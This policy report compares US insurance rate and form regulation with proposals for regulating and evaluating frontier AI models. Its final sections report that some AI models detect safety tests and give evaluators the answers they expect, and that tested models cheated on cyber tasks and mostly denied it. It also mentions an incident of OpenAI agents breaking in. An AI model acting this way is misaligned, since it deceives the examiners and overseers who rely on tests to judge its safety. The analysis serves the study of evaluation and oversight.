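To test whether chance could explain the result, Liu randomly shuffled the states' form rules 1,000 times and repeated one version of the analysis each time. The estimate of b was 0.015 with the real rules and 0.007 or less in 99% of the shuffled versions, so chance is an unlikely explanation. But the shuffled estimates averaged 0.004 instead of zero, so about a quarter of the original estimate may reflect something other than the form rules.

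Strict rate review appeared to raise expenses when Liu compared whole companies, but not in the main analysis, which accounted for differences between lines of insurance. Home, car and workers' compensation insurance have high general expenses and often face strict rate review, which could explain the company-level result. Among insurers that sold a line in only one state, Liu found a significant cost in one of three versions of the analysis.

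### Small insurers pay more

The cost of form review fell mainly on insurers that sold less than about $5 million a year in a line of insurance. Liu found no statistically significant effect above that level. Once an insurer has paid to get a form approved, it can sell the policy to any number of customers, so a large insurer spreads the cost over many more sales.

This makes the $1.8 billion total less reliable than it looks. Multiplying $265,000 by the roughly 6,850 combinations of insurer and line in the data each year gives the same total, and large insurers' premiums dominate that $265,000 average. If half of those combinations had premiums of $5 million or less, and strict review cost them 1.2% of premiums, twice the average rate, their combined cost would be no more than about $205 million. Larger insurers may have paid much of the rest, because a cost too small to detect as a share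 of their premiums can still be a lot of money, but the study doesn't show that they did.

Expanding into a new state also costs small insurers more relative to their sales. Insurance Journal (2012) reports on another study by Leverty, which compared ordinary insurers with risk retention groups. Risk retention groups are insurers owned by businesses with similar risks, and they answer mainly to one state's regulator. An ordinary insurer's compliance expenses rose by an average of $74,500 when it entered a new state. That would be about 7.5% of premiums for a company expecting to sell $1 million of insurance there, but 0.15% for one expecting to sell $50 million.

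The $74,500 is the cost of dealing with another regulator, whatever filing system that regulator uses. It could still discourage a new company from offering an unusual product in many states. Neither study tests whether small insurers are more innovative, so the effect on new products is uncertain.

### Electronic filing cut costs without ending approval

How a state runs its reviews also affects their cost. Before SERFF, the electronic filing system, insurers copied large numbers of documents and mailed them to each state. Eight states and 16 insurers took part when it launched in 1998, and 28 states made it compulsory for property and liability insurance between 2007 and 2014.

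Liu used the same expense data to study these mandates. The most exposed insurers, with at least 64% of a line's premiums in states that required SERFF, had general expenses 4.8% lower than if none of their business had been under a mandate, a saving of about $400,000 a year per line. The result is only weakly significant. Insurers with less than 10% of their business under a mandate may have paid more, perhaps because they had to train staff and buy technology for a system they used for few of their filings.

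The saving may also be larger because many insurers adopted SERFF voluntarily before a mandate, and comparing them before and after the mandate would miss what they had already saved.

The 4.8% saving is larger than the 3.1% cost of strict form review, but the two figures describe different groups of insurers, so they can't be directly subtracted. SERFF did not abolish approval or change what the law required of a policy, so a state can reduce the burden on insurers without giving up advance review. Halverson proposes going further by letting regulators review a vendor's risk model once, so that each insurer using it doesn't have to justify it again.

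### How telematics spread

Telematics is a better-documented example of a new insurance product. A phone app or a device in the car records how far, when and how someone drives, and the insurer uses the data to set the premium. In 1929 the actuary Paul Dorweiler identified mileage, speed and drivers' habits as causes of accidents, but insurers had no practical way to record them.

In 1998, Progressive became the first large American insurer to offer telematics, according to *Watch Where You're Going*, a report for the Consumer Federation of America (Heller and DeLong, 2021). Adoption was slow, and by 2019, 15% of Progressive's customers had tried its program.

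Prior approval did not keep telematics out of the market. A survey of state insurance departments in *Usage-Based Insurance and Vehicle Telematics* (Karapiperis, Birnbaum and colleagues, 2015) found programs on sale in at least 42 states, so at most nine of the 51 jurisdictions lacked them. The NAIC lists 17 jurisdictions as prior approval for car insurance in 2025. Unless many of them changed their laws after 2015, at least eight jurisdictions with prior approval already had telematics that year.

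Approval may still have delayed adoption. The survey shows only whether any program was available in a state, not how many insurers offered one or how long they had waited. But adoption was also slow because the equipment was expensive at first and many drivers didn't want their insurer to track them.

### California's limit on driving data

California restricted telematics much more tightly, through Proposition 103's limits on rating factors. Ross and Woleben (2022) reported that the state's rules effectively stopped insurers from using telematics for anything beyond mileage, such as speeding, hard braking or distracted driving. The chief executive of Root, an insurer that relies on telematics, said the law "does stifle innovation quite a bit". California accounted for about 12% of the country's private car insurance premiums in 2020, so the restriction reduced the national market for the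 technology.

California requires prior approval as well, which makes it easy to confuse the effects of the two rules. They can exist separately:

| Filing system | If the state allows data on driving behaviour | If the state allows only mileage data |
|---|---|---|
| Prior approval | The insurer can charge more for hard braking once the regulator approves the filing. | The insurer can't charge more for hard braking. California is in this position. |
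| Use and file | The insurer can charge more at once and file afterwards. | The insurer would break the law by charging more, even before it filed. |

The missing products in California are mainly evidence about the state's limit on data, and weak evidence about prior approval. Insurers still couldn't lawfully charge more for hard braking if California switched to use and file but kept the limit. If it dropped the limit and kept prior approval, they could submit a plan that did so and wait for approval.

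Approval does make the ban easier to enforce, because the department can reject a forbidden factor before any customer pays a premium based on it. Proposition 103 also gives the department some discretion over additional rating factors, so which factors insurers may use depends on the department's choices as well as the voters'.

### What drivers gained, and what they gave up

According to Progressive's own figures, the average participant in its program saves $146 every six months, and only 20% pay more. Careful drivers have the most reason to join, so the average saving doesn't show what a typical Californian would gain. It also doesn't show whether people drive more safely when their insurer monitors them.

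Karapiperis and colleagues describe repeated attempts by the Federal Highway Administration to fund before-and-after studies of insurance priced by the mile or minute, but no study from the earlier attempts had gone ahead. Most of the two million or more people then enrolled in telematics received little personal advice on how to reduce their risk and premium. If drivers don't know which habits raise their price, telematics may help insurers find safer customers without leading anyone to drive more safely.

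Consumer advocates see a benefit in waiting until the rules are ready. Heller and DeLong warn that insurers could misuse driving data, or use algorithms that charge some racial groups more. They found that, with a few exceptions, regulators had no systematic way to assess telematics. They want insurers to get informed consent, test for unequal effects, let customers see their data and stop selling it for other purposes. Slower adoption meant fewer drivers handed over their data before those protections existed.

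Advance review could help regulators enforce such rules. Karapiperis and colleagues acknowledge that telematics pricing is harder to review thoroughly when insurers can use a plan before the regulator has finished examining it.

But waiting may prolong unfair pricing. Heller and DeLong support telematics in principle because it could replace factors such as credit scores, education and occupation, which often raise prices for people with lower incomes. Insurers may keep using those factors, though. Jeffrey Brewer of APCIA, an industry association, told Ross and Woleben that insurers need a wide variety of information about drivers, and rejected separating "driving" from "non-driving" factors. If insurers simply add telematics to the factors they already use, some safe drivers will get a discount on a price that was already unfairly high.

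## Regulators' careers, elections and industry influence

State insurance commissioners, who approve or refuse insurance prices, serve a median of less than four years, according to a 2016 investigation by the Center for Public Integrity, a news organisation. Governors appoint most commissioners, and voters elect them in about a dozen states. A commissioner who is considering a rate increase may also be thinking about the next election or the next job. Economists have studied whether elections and career prospects affect prices and how departments treat insurers that are running out of money.

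### Two theories of regulation

Stigler (1971), in *The Theory of Economic Regulation*, argued that regulation is usually "acquired by the industry" and run mainly for its benefit. Each company has a lot to gain from a favourable rule, so it pays for lobbying and campaigns, while each customer loses too little to fight back. Stigler expected industries to seek the government's help in keeping out new competitors and fixing prices, which many companies can't easily do by themselves. Economists call this regulatory capture, although Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*, point out that the article never used the phrase.

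Sam Peltzman, a former student of Stigler's, gave voters a larger part in 1976. In Peltzman's model, an official chooses the price that brings the most political support:

support = M(price, industry profit)

An official's political support falls as the price rises, because customers vote, and grows with profit, because companies reward officials who help them. The official raises the price until one more small increase would lose as much support from customers as it gained from companies. The chosen price is between the competitive price and the monopoly price. If costs rise by $100 per customer, the official might allow a price increase of only $60, so that customers and companies share the burden. Officials can't hold prices below the competitive level for long, because companies would leave, as insurers did in New Jersey.

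Stigler's theory fits the decades of insurance regulation when approval protected the bureaus' prices, and Peltzman's fits the later years when regulators held prices down for angry voters.

Peltzman later concluded that Stigler had overstated regulatory capture. In a passage quoted in Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022), he argues that industries often resist new regulation but then play "a prominent role in what these agencies do".

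### Ambition and car insurance prices

Grace and Phillips (2008), in *Regulator performance, regulatory environment and outcomes*, examined how commissioners' careers related to car insurance prices from 1985 to 2002. Overall, drivers paid about the same per dollar of claims in prior approval states as in states with competitive rating, but prices differed with the kind of commissioner in charge.

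| Commissioner in a state that regulated prices | Unit price compared with competitive states |
|---|---|
| Won the job in an election | Higher |
| Later sought higher elected office | Higher |
| Later joined the insurance industry | Slightly higher |
| Later took another state government job | No significant difference |
| Called themselves a consumer advocate | Lower, on weaker evidence |

The effect was largest among commissioners who sought higher office, according to *Tracking State Insurance Commissioners* (2026), a report by the Revolving Door Project, an advocacy group that campaigns against industry influence. Grace and Phillips suggested that these commissioners were trying "to gain favor with the industry" so that it would support their later campaigns. This could work because voters see their premiums but can't easily tell whether the cost of claims justifies them.

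It is still surprising that elected commissioners allowed higher prices, since voters want cheap insurance. *Do Elections Delay Regulatory Action?* (Leverty and Grace, 2018) cites research that found the opposite pattern in electricity, with lower prices in states that elected their regulators. It also cites a study that found life insurers doing business in California lost market value when the state switched to an elected commissioner, evidently because investors expected an elected commissioner to be tougher.

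Some feature of the states other than how they choose commissioners may have raised car insurance prices, since few states elect their commissioners and states rarely change the method. A commissioner's later career is also an imperfect guide to earlier motives. Someone who approved prices that favored insurers for reasons unrelated to career plans might still have found it easier to raise campaign money afterwards.

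### Approvals before and after elections

Long-term care insurance pays for help with everyday tasks such as washing and dressing. Customers often buy it in middle age and may not claim for 20 or 30 years. Many insurers set their original prices too low, partly because they underestimated the cost of care and overestimated how many customers would stop paying premiums. They then needed to raise premiums for existing customers, and in most cases a state regulator had to approve the increases.

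The most direct evidence that politics affects prior approval comes from *The Effect of Political Frictions on the Pricing and Supply of Insurance* (Liu and Liu, 2024). It compared requests that the same insurer made for the same policy at the same time in different states, so differences between insurers or policies can't explain the results. Regulators were 13% more likely to approve a request after an election year, and granted 4% more of the requested amount.

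An earlier version, *The Effect of Political Frictions on Long Term Care Insurance* (Liu and Liu, 2019), supports the idea that regulators worried about votes. Approaching elections had less effect on those who had won by a large margin. Democratic regulators were stricter than Republicans overall, but elections affected both parties equally.

Insurers were also more likely to leave the market when regulators granted less of the increase they requested. An insurer that received one standard deviation less, which is a fairly typical variation, was 20% more likely to leave the next year. Some of those insurers might have left anyway, since a company in serious trouble is likely to ask for an increase that no regulator would grant. The number of companies selling long-term care policies fell from over 100 at its peak to fewer than 30 in 2016, and the original pricing mistakes probably caused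 much of that decline.

Elected commissioners can allow higher car insurance prices on average and still delay unpopular increases until after an election. Long-term care customers may also be unusually willing to complain, because an older person who has paid premiums for decades can't easily find another policy.

### Does campaign money buy favourable decisions?

The Center for Public Integrity found that insurers and their employees were among the top donors to candidates for commissioner in at least six of the 11 states that elected one. Four of those states banned contributions from the industry.

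Companies may donate to candidates who already agree with them, so donations alone don't prove influence. Fouirnaies and Fowler (2021), in *Do campaign contributions buy favorable policies?*, therefore studied states that changed their limits on corporate contributions. If contributions buy favours, insurers should do worse after a state restricts contributions. They found little sign of this across a range of measures of how well the industry did. However, some results suggested that contributions help insurers in states with elected commissioners, which would fit Grace and Phillips's explanation for higher prices.

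Wen's *Political Donations and Rent-Seeking* finds contrary evidence in health insurance, using insurers' donations from 2002 to 2022. In states with more corruption, bigger donors collected more premiums from public insurance programmes, and regulators were less likely to order corrections after examining these insurers' finances. After the Supreme Court made corruption harder to prosecute in 2016, insurers' premiums from public programmes rose by about $15 million more in high-corruption states than in low-corruption ones.

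These results may be compatible. Fouirnaies and Fowler looked for benefits to the whole industry, whereas Wen looked for benefits to individual donors, and one insurer can win a contract that another loses. States were also changing their public health insurance programmes around 2016, which could account for some of the rise in premiums. Wen's main results concern public contracts and financial supervision, so they provide little evidence on whether donations help insurers get prices approved.

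### Lenient supervision by future insurance employees

Officials who supervise insurers after the fact have just as many chances to help the industry. State departments check insurers' finances for as long as they operate, whether or not the state approves their prices. At least once every five years, a department sends auditors to examine whether an insurer can pay its claims and whether its accounts are accurate. The commissioner can order an exam earlier and decides what the insurer must do about the findings. An exam takes eight months on average and can cost the insurer millions of dollars.

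Tenekedjieva (2021), in *The Revolving Door and Insurance Solvency Regulation*, traced the careers of 271 commissioners who served between 2000 and 2018. About 38% of them went to work in the insurance industry afterwards. While in office, this group differed from other commissioners:

- They carried out 9% fewer exams a year.
- They were 13.6% less likely to order an early exam of an insurer with the same measured risk.
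- Their exams were 7% less likely to make an insurer correct its accounts, and the gap was wider for large insurers, the most likely future employers.

The regulators who did fewer exams were also slower to examine insurers whose capital had fallen, and they didn't make up for it with other penalties. If they had done fewer exams because they knew the industry well and could spot trouble without one, they should have been quicker to examine these insurers.

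Companies might also simply hire people who were lenient by temperament. To test this, Tenekedjieva used changes in "cooling-off" laws, which temporarily restrict former officials from taking certain private jobs. States changed these laws 14 times between 2000 and 2017. When states tightened the restrictions, commissioners who later joined the industry became stricter, so the prospect of a job seems to have influenced them.

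The paper's most quoted figure is less reliable. Tenekedjieva estimates that lenient supervision may lead consumers to overpay by up to $27 billion a year. The estimate takes the fall in an insurer's sales after it corrects its accounts and applies it to the corrections that lenient commissioners failed to require. It therefore measures how much people spend with insurers that look safer than they are, though most of those customers still get insurance for their money.

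The effect of industry job prospects on regulators also depends on the setting. Tenekedjieva cites research that found the opposite at the Federal Reserve and the Securities and Exchange Commission, where officials who later joined the industry had been stricter than their colleagues. Officials can impress future employers by being expert and demanding as well as by being lenient.

### Waiting until after the election

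Leverty and Grace studied how elections affect whether regulators intervene in failing insurers that the state should take over. They combined financial data on about 3,200 property and liability insurers with the dates of 300 elections between 1989 and 2011. Election dates were fixed in advance and differed between states, so insurers in states without an approaching election served as a comparison group. The chance that a regulator would intervene fell by 78% in the year before an election.

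Such action is rare. In a 2013 draft, Leverty and Grace count an average of 11.7 cases a year among about 2,300 insurers, or roughly one in 200. A 78% fall would reduce that to about one in 900.

The raw counts in the draft show a much smaller difference. Regulators acted against 57 insurers in the year before an election and 66 in the year after, a gap that chance could explain. The gap was wider within six months of the election, with 21 cases before and 43 after. Much of the 78% must therefore come from the statistical adjustments for insurers' finances and other differences. The evidence that regulators delay action is stronger than the evidence for the size of the effect.

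Leverty and Grace also checked whether departments were just busier around elections. Neither the number of solvency staff nor the number of routine exams changed with the election calendar. The number of exams that the commissioner specially requested did change, even though the number of insurers that qualified for one did not.

Elected commissioners delayed before every election, while appointed ones delayed only when the governor who had appointed them faced a close race. Delay also seems to have made failures more expensive. The Wisconsin School of Business, summarizing the research, reports that it added 40 to 48 cents for every dollar of the insurer's assets. For an insurer with $100 million in assets, that is at least $40 million, much of which falls on customers and taxpayers.

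Delays before elections shrank, especially among appointed commissioners, under a law that limited regulators' discretion. Since 1994, regulators have had to take control of an insurer whose capital falls below 70% of a required level. Between 70% and 100%, they may act but don't have to.

### A refusal on file and an exam that never happened

Tenekedjieva's findings, like Leverty and Grace's, are about continuing supervision, while Liu and Liu's are about advance approval. Political pressure and industry influence appear in both systems, so a government can't avoid them by choosing one over the other.

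The influence of careers, elections and industry on regulators may be easier to detect under prior approval than under later supervision. A rate filing leaves a dated request and a dated answer, so Liu and Liu could compare how different states responded to the same request. An exam that a commissioner never orders leaves no such record. Leverty and Grace had to infer from insurers' accounts which companies should have attracted regulators' attention, and their estimate depends on having identified those companies correctly.

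An approval decision may also leave a losing party with a reason to object. An insurer knows when a department has refused its rate increase and can appeal. In California, an intervenor can challenge an increase that seems too high. By contrast, when a commissioner postpones an exam of an insurer, the insurer welcomes the delay and its customers don't know about it.

The Center for Public Integrity describes an Arkansas case that shows how a losing party can help get a regulator's ruling overturned. The commissioner there heard a hospital's complaint against United Healthcare while repeatedly meeting the insurer's lawyers and lobbyists for meals and drinks. She ruled for the insurer in 2008 and later went to work for it. A judge threw out her orders nearly two years afterwards because of "an appearance of impropriety". The dispute was about billing, but like a contested rate filing, it involved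 a formal ruling and an opponent who wanted to overturn it.

Requiring formal decisions doesn't make officials independent. When no one opposes a filing, a regulator friendly to the industry can approve it with as little public notice as another regulator can ignore a failing company. Publicity also exposes decisions to political pressure. Before an election, a commissioner gets good press for refusing a rate increase and bad press for closing an insurer, so the same election can make the commissioner too strict about prices and too lenient about solvency.

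A commissioner who delays a decision on a rate filing can keep the old price in force, although deemer provisions limit such delays. If a commissioner delays acting on evidence that an insurer is failing, the insurer can keep selling policies. The 1994 law limits that delay.

### The dispute over capture in AI

Opponents of AI regulation already use Stigler's argument. Trump's former AI adviser David Sacks called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios in *AI leaders beg* (2026).

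The charge deserves to be taken seriously. Stigler expected established companies to seek rules that keep competitors out, and Amodei, the head of a leading AI company, is proposing rules that any challenger would have to meet. Compliance often costs small companies more relative to their sales, as it did for small insurers under form review. Conversable Economist gives drug approval and the banking rules that followed the 2008 financial crisis as other examples. A shared waiting period would also reduce competition between the leading companies, and the heads of several of them supported Amodei's earlier call for a slowdown.

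But parts of the plan would be strange choices for a company that wanted protection. The government could block Anthropic's own training runs, and the wait would delay whichever company had the strongest new model. Industries also normally want to be shielded from lawsuits, and the plan wouldn't do that. Small companies that don't build frontier models would avoid most of the cost, but a challenger would start paying it just as it caught up with the leaders. The effect on competition therefore depends on how expensive the tests are and whether a new company can pass them as easily as an old one.

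A rule can help established companies and protect the public at the same time, so Sacks's charge doesn't settle whether AI models are dangerous enough to need approval. Peltzman's later view suggests paying at least as much attention to who runs the regulatory system once it exists.

That is a particular problem for AI because outside examiners depend heavily on the companies. An insurance commissioner can order an exam and choose the auditors, even though the insurer pays. Under the 2026 executive order, AI companies decide whether to submit a model. Anthropic's draft bill would let companies pay their evaluators, and Amodei's plan would place evaluators inside the companies. Working there would give evaluators better information, but they might come to see their hosts as colleagues or future employers. Cooling-off rules could reduce the risk from future employment, but they would also make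 it harder to recruit people who know how frontier models work.

Evaluators also need a company's staff to speak freely, and a dispute at OpenAI shows how this can fail. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Associated Press, 2026) reports both sides. OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

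The researchers reject that account and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests ahead of safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, an outside evaluator that had investigated the July break-in by OpenAI's agents. He said that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared that OpenAI's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

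Companies can have legitimate reasons to control sensitive information, and the two accounts alone don't show whether these researchers misused any. But even if OpenAI was right about the breach, its remaining employees may now tell evaluators less, because the company decides afterwards which conversations were acceptable. A law could reduce that risk by giving evaluators a right to the information and protecting the employees who provide it.

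## Whether regulators can judge the models they review

Even an independent reviewer can approve a bad model if they don't understand it. Insurance departments have faced this problem since insurers began replacing simple tables of past losses with statistical models and, later, machine learning. The problem is harder for governments that test AI systems, because some of those systems can detect when they are being tested.

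### From tables to models

Under the older method, an insurer sorted its past claims by one characteristic at a time. If young drivers cost twice as much as older ones, it charged them twice as much, and a reviewer could check the sum by hand. This goes wrong when characteristics overlap, as in this invented group of 1,000 drivers:

| Driver and car | Number of drivers | Average claims |
|---|---|---|
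| Older driver, ordinary car | 780 | $500 |
| Young driver, ordinary car | 120 | $1,000 |
| Older driver, sports car | 20 | $750 |
| Young driver, sports car | 80 | $1,500 |

Being young doubles the cost of claims, and driving a sports car adds 50%. But claims average $1,350 for sports cars and $567 for ordinary cars, a ratio of 2.4 rather than 1.5, because most sports car drivers are young. The ratio for age is also 2.4. An insurer that multiplied the base cost of $500 by both ratios would expect claims of about $2,800 from a young driver with a sports car, when the true figure is $1,500.

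A generalised linear model (GLM) avoids this by estimating all the factors together:

expected claims = base × age factor × car factor × any other factors

In this example a GLM would find the correct factors, 2 and 1.5. It still produces a list of factors that a reviewer can read, but some newer methods don't. A gradient boosting machine, for example, combines hundreds or thousands of small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. Norman Niami of APCIA told regulators that companies could show them every tree, but that such long documentation might add no insight.

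*Artificial Intelligence and Insurance Regulation* (Cole, Fier and Marzen, 2026), an article in the *Journal of Insurance Regulation*, summarises NAIC surveys in which 88% of car insurers and 70% of home insurers used, planned to use or were exploring AI or machine learning. For setting rates, the shares were 40% and 46%. The car survey dates from 2021, so current use is probably higher.

### What a reviewer has to check

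An NAIC committee adopted national guidance on these models in December 2020, according to JD Supra. The NAIC's *Regulatory Review of Predictive Models White Paper* addresses how regulators can determine whether a model used in a rate filing complies with state law. The NAIC designed it around generalized linear models and acknowledges that reviewers would have to adapt its list of questions for other types. The paper also ranks information by level of detail, and reviewers typically request the most detailed level only if they have serious concerns about the rates.

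Judging a model starts with its data. In a letter included in the NAIC's *Casualty Actuarial and Statistical (C) Task Force* (2025), Kris DeFrain gives the example of a two-year-old roof that would earn its owner a 50% discount. If the insurer's data supplier has no record of the roof's age, the insurer may classify it as "unknown" and never ask the owner.

Pennsylvania's Michael McKenney asked at an August 2025 meeting whether an insurer should use a variable that is missing for one customer in four. Roosevelt Mosley, an actuary speaking at APCIA's invitation, replied that the other three would get a more accurate price, according to the NAIC's minutes. Both had a point, and a statistical test cannot determine how much inaccuracy is acceptable for the fourth customer. Pennsylvania's draft regulation would require insurers to ask customers for the missing information, but would exempt variables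 with no more than 2.5% of values missing.

Reviewers then ask whether each variable belongs in the model. They often check its p-value, the chance of seeing a pattern at least as strong if the variable had no real effect. In a large enough dataset, even a trivial effect will pass this test, so reviewers also want a plausible reason why the variable affects risk. NAMIC objected that insurers choose variables because they correlate with losses, and that demanding explanations makes the process subjective.

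North Dakota's insurance commissioner, Jon Godfread, defends the demand for a clear causal explanation. According to Nibbelin's *Leveraging Actuarial Guardianship for AI Governance*, Godfread said that making a complex model understandable is the "hardest part" of getting it approved, and that a model without such an explanation will probably meet resistance however accurate it is. The demand protects customers from accidental patterns, but it may also lead regulators to reject variables that do predict claims.

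A permitted variable can also stand in for a forbidden one, as shopping habits might for a customer's race. In United Policyholders' *Regulators and the Predictive Modeling Challenge*, Dorothy Andrews, an actuary at the NAIC, recalls that when she worked for an insurer, its lawyers had to approve every variable. She suspects some other companies don't require this.

Finally, the reviewer checks whether the model predicts claims that the insurer did not use to build it. The insurer can sort customers from the lowest predicted cost to the highest, divide them into groups and compare each group's predicted claims with its actual ones. Repeating the test with data from other years shows whether the model is stable. A model that passes can still become less accurate as roads, cars and repair costs change.

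### The NAIC's shared reviewers

Few departments can do all this for every filing, so the NAIC began building a shared review service in 2018. The NAIC's draft manual of June 2025 describes the process:

1. The state collects the insurer's documents and searches a confidential database for an earlier review of the same model.
2. If it still wants help, NAIC staff reply within two business days with a date by which they can finish.
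3. Staff write a technical report. The state decides what to ask the insurer and whether the model complies with its law.
4. Staff reserve time for two further reviews of the insurer's answers, and aim to finish each within 30 days.

States pay nothing for an NAIC review. Each state can normally submit only two new models a month. The NAIC concentrates on the 20 largest insurance groups and on vendors operating in at least ten states. It reserves at least four slots a month for states with short legal deadlines, often 30 days.

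APCIA argued that an insurer's size is a poor guide to risk, since large insurers can afford better modellers. But a mistake in a large insurer's model also affects more customers. Similarly, if NAIC staff miss an error in a model, it may go unnoticed in every state that relies on their shared report.

The staff do not recommend approval or rejection, and they do not test whether a model has unequal effects on different groups. Even so, a consulting firm told a webinar that the team had accepted its model. Christian Citarella of New Hampshire, who chairs the task force responsible for the manual, corrected this claim, according to minutes in the NAIC's *Casualty Actuarial and Statistical (C) Task Force* (2026). At the same meeting, an Indiana regulator asked whether the team alerts states when it finds a fundamental flaw. Andrews replied that the team records all issues in its report and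 posts them to the database, so regulators have to look there.

The service also shows how little expertise some departments have. The NAIC cites the resignation of a state's model expert as one reason a state might sign up before it needs a review. In February 2026, regulators were still planning basic training in reviewing rate filings, and Connecticut's George Bradner asked for a recording to show new staff.

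NAMIC wants states to rebuild their own teams, and reported that its members generally found NAIC reviews slower than state ones. NAMIC also cautioned against developing more actuarial expertise at the national level, in the NAIC's *Summary of Comments Proposed 2026 Budget*. The NAIC has money to expand. Its *Reconciliation of Revenue/Expense Changes to the 2026 Budget* lists planned spending of about $186.7 million for 2026, but that covers the whole organisation.

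### Florida's standards for hurricane models

Catastrophe models are harder to check against results than car insurance models. Car insurers see thousands of claims a year, whereas catastrophe models deal with rare and very costly events, according to speakers cited in Mondaq's *US NAIC Summer 2024 National Meeting Highlights*.

Suppose a vendor estimates that a $50 billion hurricane loss happens once in 100 years on average, when it really happens once in 50. The chance of going 30 years without one is 74% at the vendor's rate and 55% at the true rate. A reviewer who saw no such loss in 30 years would therefore have very little evidence about which rate is right.

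Florida responded by examining how the models work. Its legislature created the Florida Commission on Hurricane Loss Projection Methodology in 1995, three years after Hurricane Andrew bankrupted several insurers. The commission has 12 members, including actuaries, a meteorologist, a statistician, a computer scientist and a structural engineer. The state's hurricane reinsurance fund pays for its staff support.

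A vendor submits its model with evidence that it meets the commission's published standards, which cover weather, building damage, statistics, insurance calculations and software. A team of specialists then visits the vendor to question its staff and inspect material that the vendor won't publish. The commission discusses trade secrets in closed session and votes in public. A model must meet every standard, and vendors need a new review when the standards or their models change.

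Once the commission accepts a model, insurers can use it in their rate filings without proving its scientific basis again. The insurance regulator still reviews the rest of the filing. But accepted models can produce very different loss estimates for the same house, so an insurer may prefer the one that supports a higher price.

The limits of this review became clear after 2006, when the modelling company RMS forecast five years of unusually high hurricane losses. Florida kept homeowners' rates tied to the long-term record, and no hurricane then struck the state until 2016. That lull counts against the forecast, but it was also far longer than the historical record would suggest. Reinsurers could still use the forecast because the commission doesn't review their prices, and insurers could pass higher reinsurance costs on to homeowners.

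### California's review of wildfire models

Lara's 2024 rules apply a similar idea to wildfire models in California. A vendor or insurer can ask the insurance department to review a model before any insurer uses it in a rate filing. Department specialists question the vendor and decide what information later filings must include, and the public can take part. The department finished its first wildfire review, of a Verisk model, in July 2025, and reviews of models from Moody's and Karen Clark & Company soon after.

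This is close to the single review of vendors' models that Halverson proposed. The department does not approve anyone's prices in the review, and it is too early to tell from the models' performance whether it missed something important. Consumer Watchdog objected that secret models would make it hard for the public to challenge an increase.

A public model could help regulators judge private ones. Florida funds one, built by Florida International University, and the state's regulator can compare its results with those of private vendors' models. California has worked with a state university on plans for a public wildfire model.

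More states will soon need this expertise. Insurers have mostly used past losses to price cover for thunderstorm, hail and tornado damage, but the NAIC's catastrophe model centre expects newer storm models to appear in rate filings, according to Mondaq's *US NAIC Spring 2026 National Meeting Highlights*.

### Trade secrets

Even a skilled reviewer can do little without access to the model. In the surveys that Cole and colleagues summarise, about 16% of home insurers and 12% of health insurers used outside data or models under contracts that limited what they could disclose to regulators. An insurance department may regulate the insurer but have no authority over the vendor that has the missing information.

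The NAIC is considering a framework under which some vendors would register with regulators. By March 2026, a working group was reviewing industry comments that might narrow the framework, according to Mondaq's *NAIC Spring 2026 Meeting*. By August, the group had published a proposal covering vendors of pricing and underwriting models, according to Willkie's *NAIC Report* (2026).

Companies fear that regulators will leak valuable information. R Street argued in 2019 that under the NAIC's draft guidance, states would collect material whose disclosure could breach confidentiality. The NAIC now limits its database to regulators and keeps its reports confidential. But this secrecy also frustrates insurers. Allstate asked the NAIC to tell companies when it was reviewing their models and to give them the report, which would let them improve later filings and correct the reviewers' mistakes.

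### Who examines AI models

Four main outside bodies examine AI models in the United States and Europe. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes itself as the "largest government team dedicated to AI safety and security research" in the world. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) belongs to the Commerce Department. The EU AI Office enforces the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, and METR is an independent American non-profit.

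| Examiner | Staff and money | Access to models |
|---|---|---|
| AISI | More than 100 technical staff and about £66 million a year in 2025 | Voluntary agreements with developers |
| CAISI | Up to $10 million from Congress in 2024, under its earlier name | Voluntary agreements with developers |
| EU AI Office | More than 125 staff in 2025, including lawyers and policy officials | Legal power to demand documents and access |
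| METR | A few dozen staff in 2025, funded mainly by donations | Agreements with each developer |

These teams are large compared with an insurance department that depends on one model expert. But AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* says the institute studied more than 30 advanced systems in two years, covering subjects as different as cyberattacks and biology, while an insurance reviewer only has to judge whether a model predicts claims lawfully.

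The examiners also have little time. The American executive order allows up to 30 days, about a third of the average wait for car insurance approval in the prior approval states that Milliman listed. METR had about four weeks with OpenAI's GPT-5 before the model's release in August 2025. METR also needed approval from OpenAI's legal and communications staff to publish its report, whereas an insurer can't veto an insurance department's findings.

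Only the EU AI Office can compel a developer to cooperate. The others rely on developers' goodwill for early access, technical help and information about how a model was trained. A developer that dislikes an evaluator's findings could offer less next time, so even an evaluator that takes no payment has a reason to avoid a dispute.

Even well-funded testers can face other limits. AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests after an incident in 2026. It had improved security enough to resume most testing by October, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

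### When a model behaves differently during a test

A fixed insurance pricing formula gives the same price for the same driver whether or not a regulator is testing it. Advanced AI models, however, can detect signs that a situation is artificial. AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026) reports OpenAI's finding that its newer models can often detect when someone is testing them and may then give the answers the evaluator expects.

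This can make a clean test result worth much less. Suppose an examiner runs 1,000 realistic tests and sees no dangerous behaviour. If the model acts as it would in ordinary use, the examiner can be 95% confident that it misbehaves in fewer than about 0.3% of similar situations. The calculation uses a standard rule of thumb:

highest plausible failure rate = 3 ÷ number of informative tests

If the model recognises 90% of the tests and behaves well in all of those, only about 100 are informative, and the limit rises tenfold to 3%. The examiner usually won't know how many tests the model recognised, and so can't calculate the limit. Running more tests of the same kind may not help much if the model recognises nearly all of them.

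Car regulators have faced a simpler version of this problem. Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to detect official emissions tests and pollute less during them. The cars passed, and the deception was discovered after researchers measured emissions on the road. Volkswagen's engineers did this on purpose, whereas an AI model may learn to recognise tests without its developer intending it.

Cheating can also make test results misleading, because it can make a model look more skilled than it is. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reports that AISI examined five leading models for cheating on cyber tasks and all five cheated. Most didn't admit it when asked. A model that recognises a safety test, however, can look safer than it is, so an examiner can't assume that errors in test results will always lead to too much caution.

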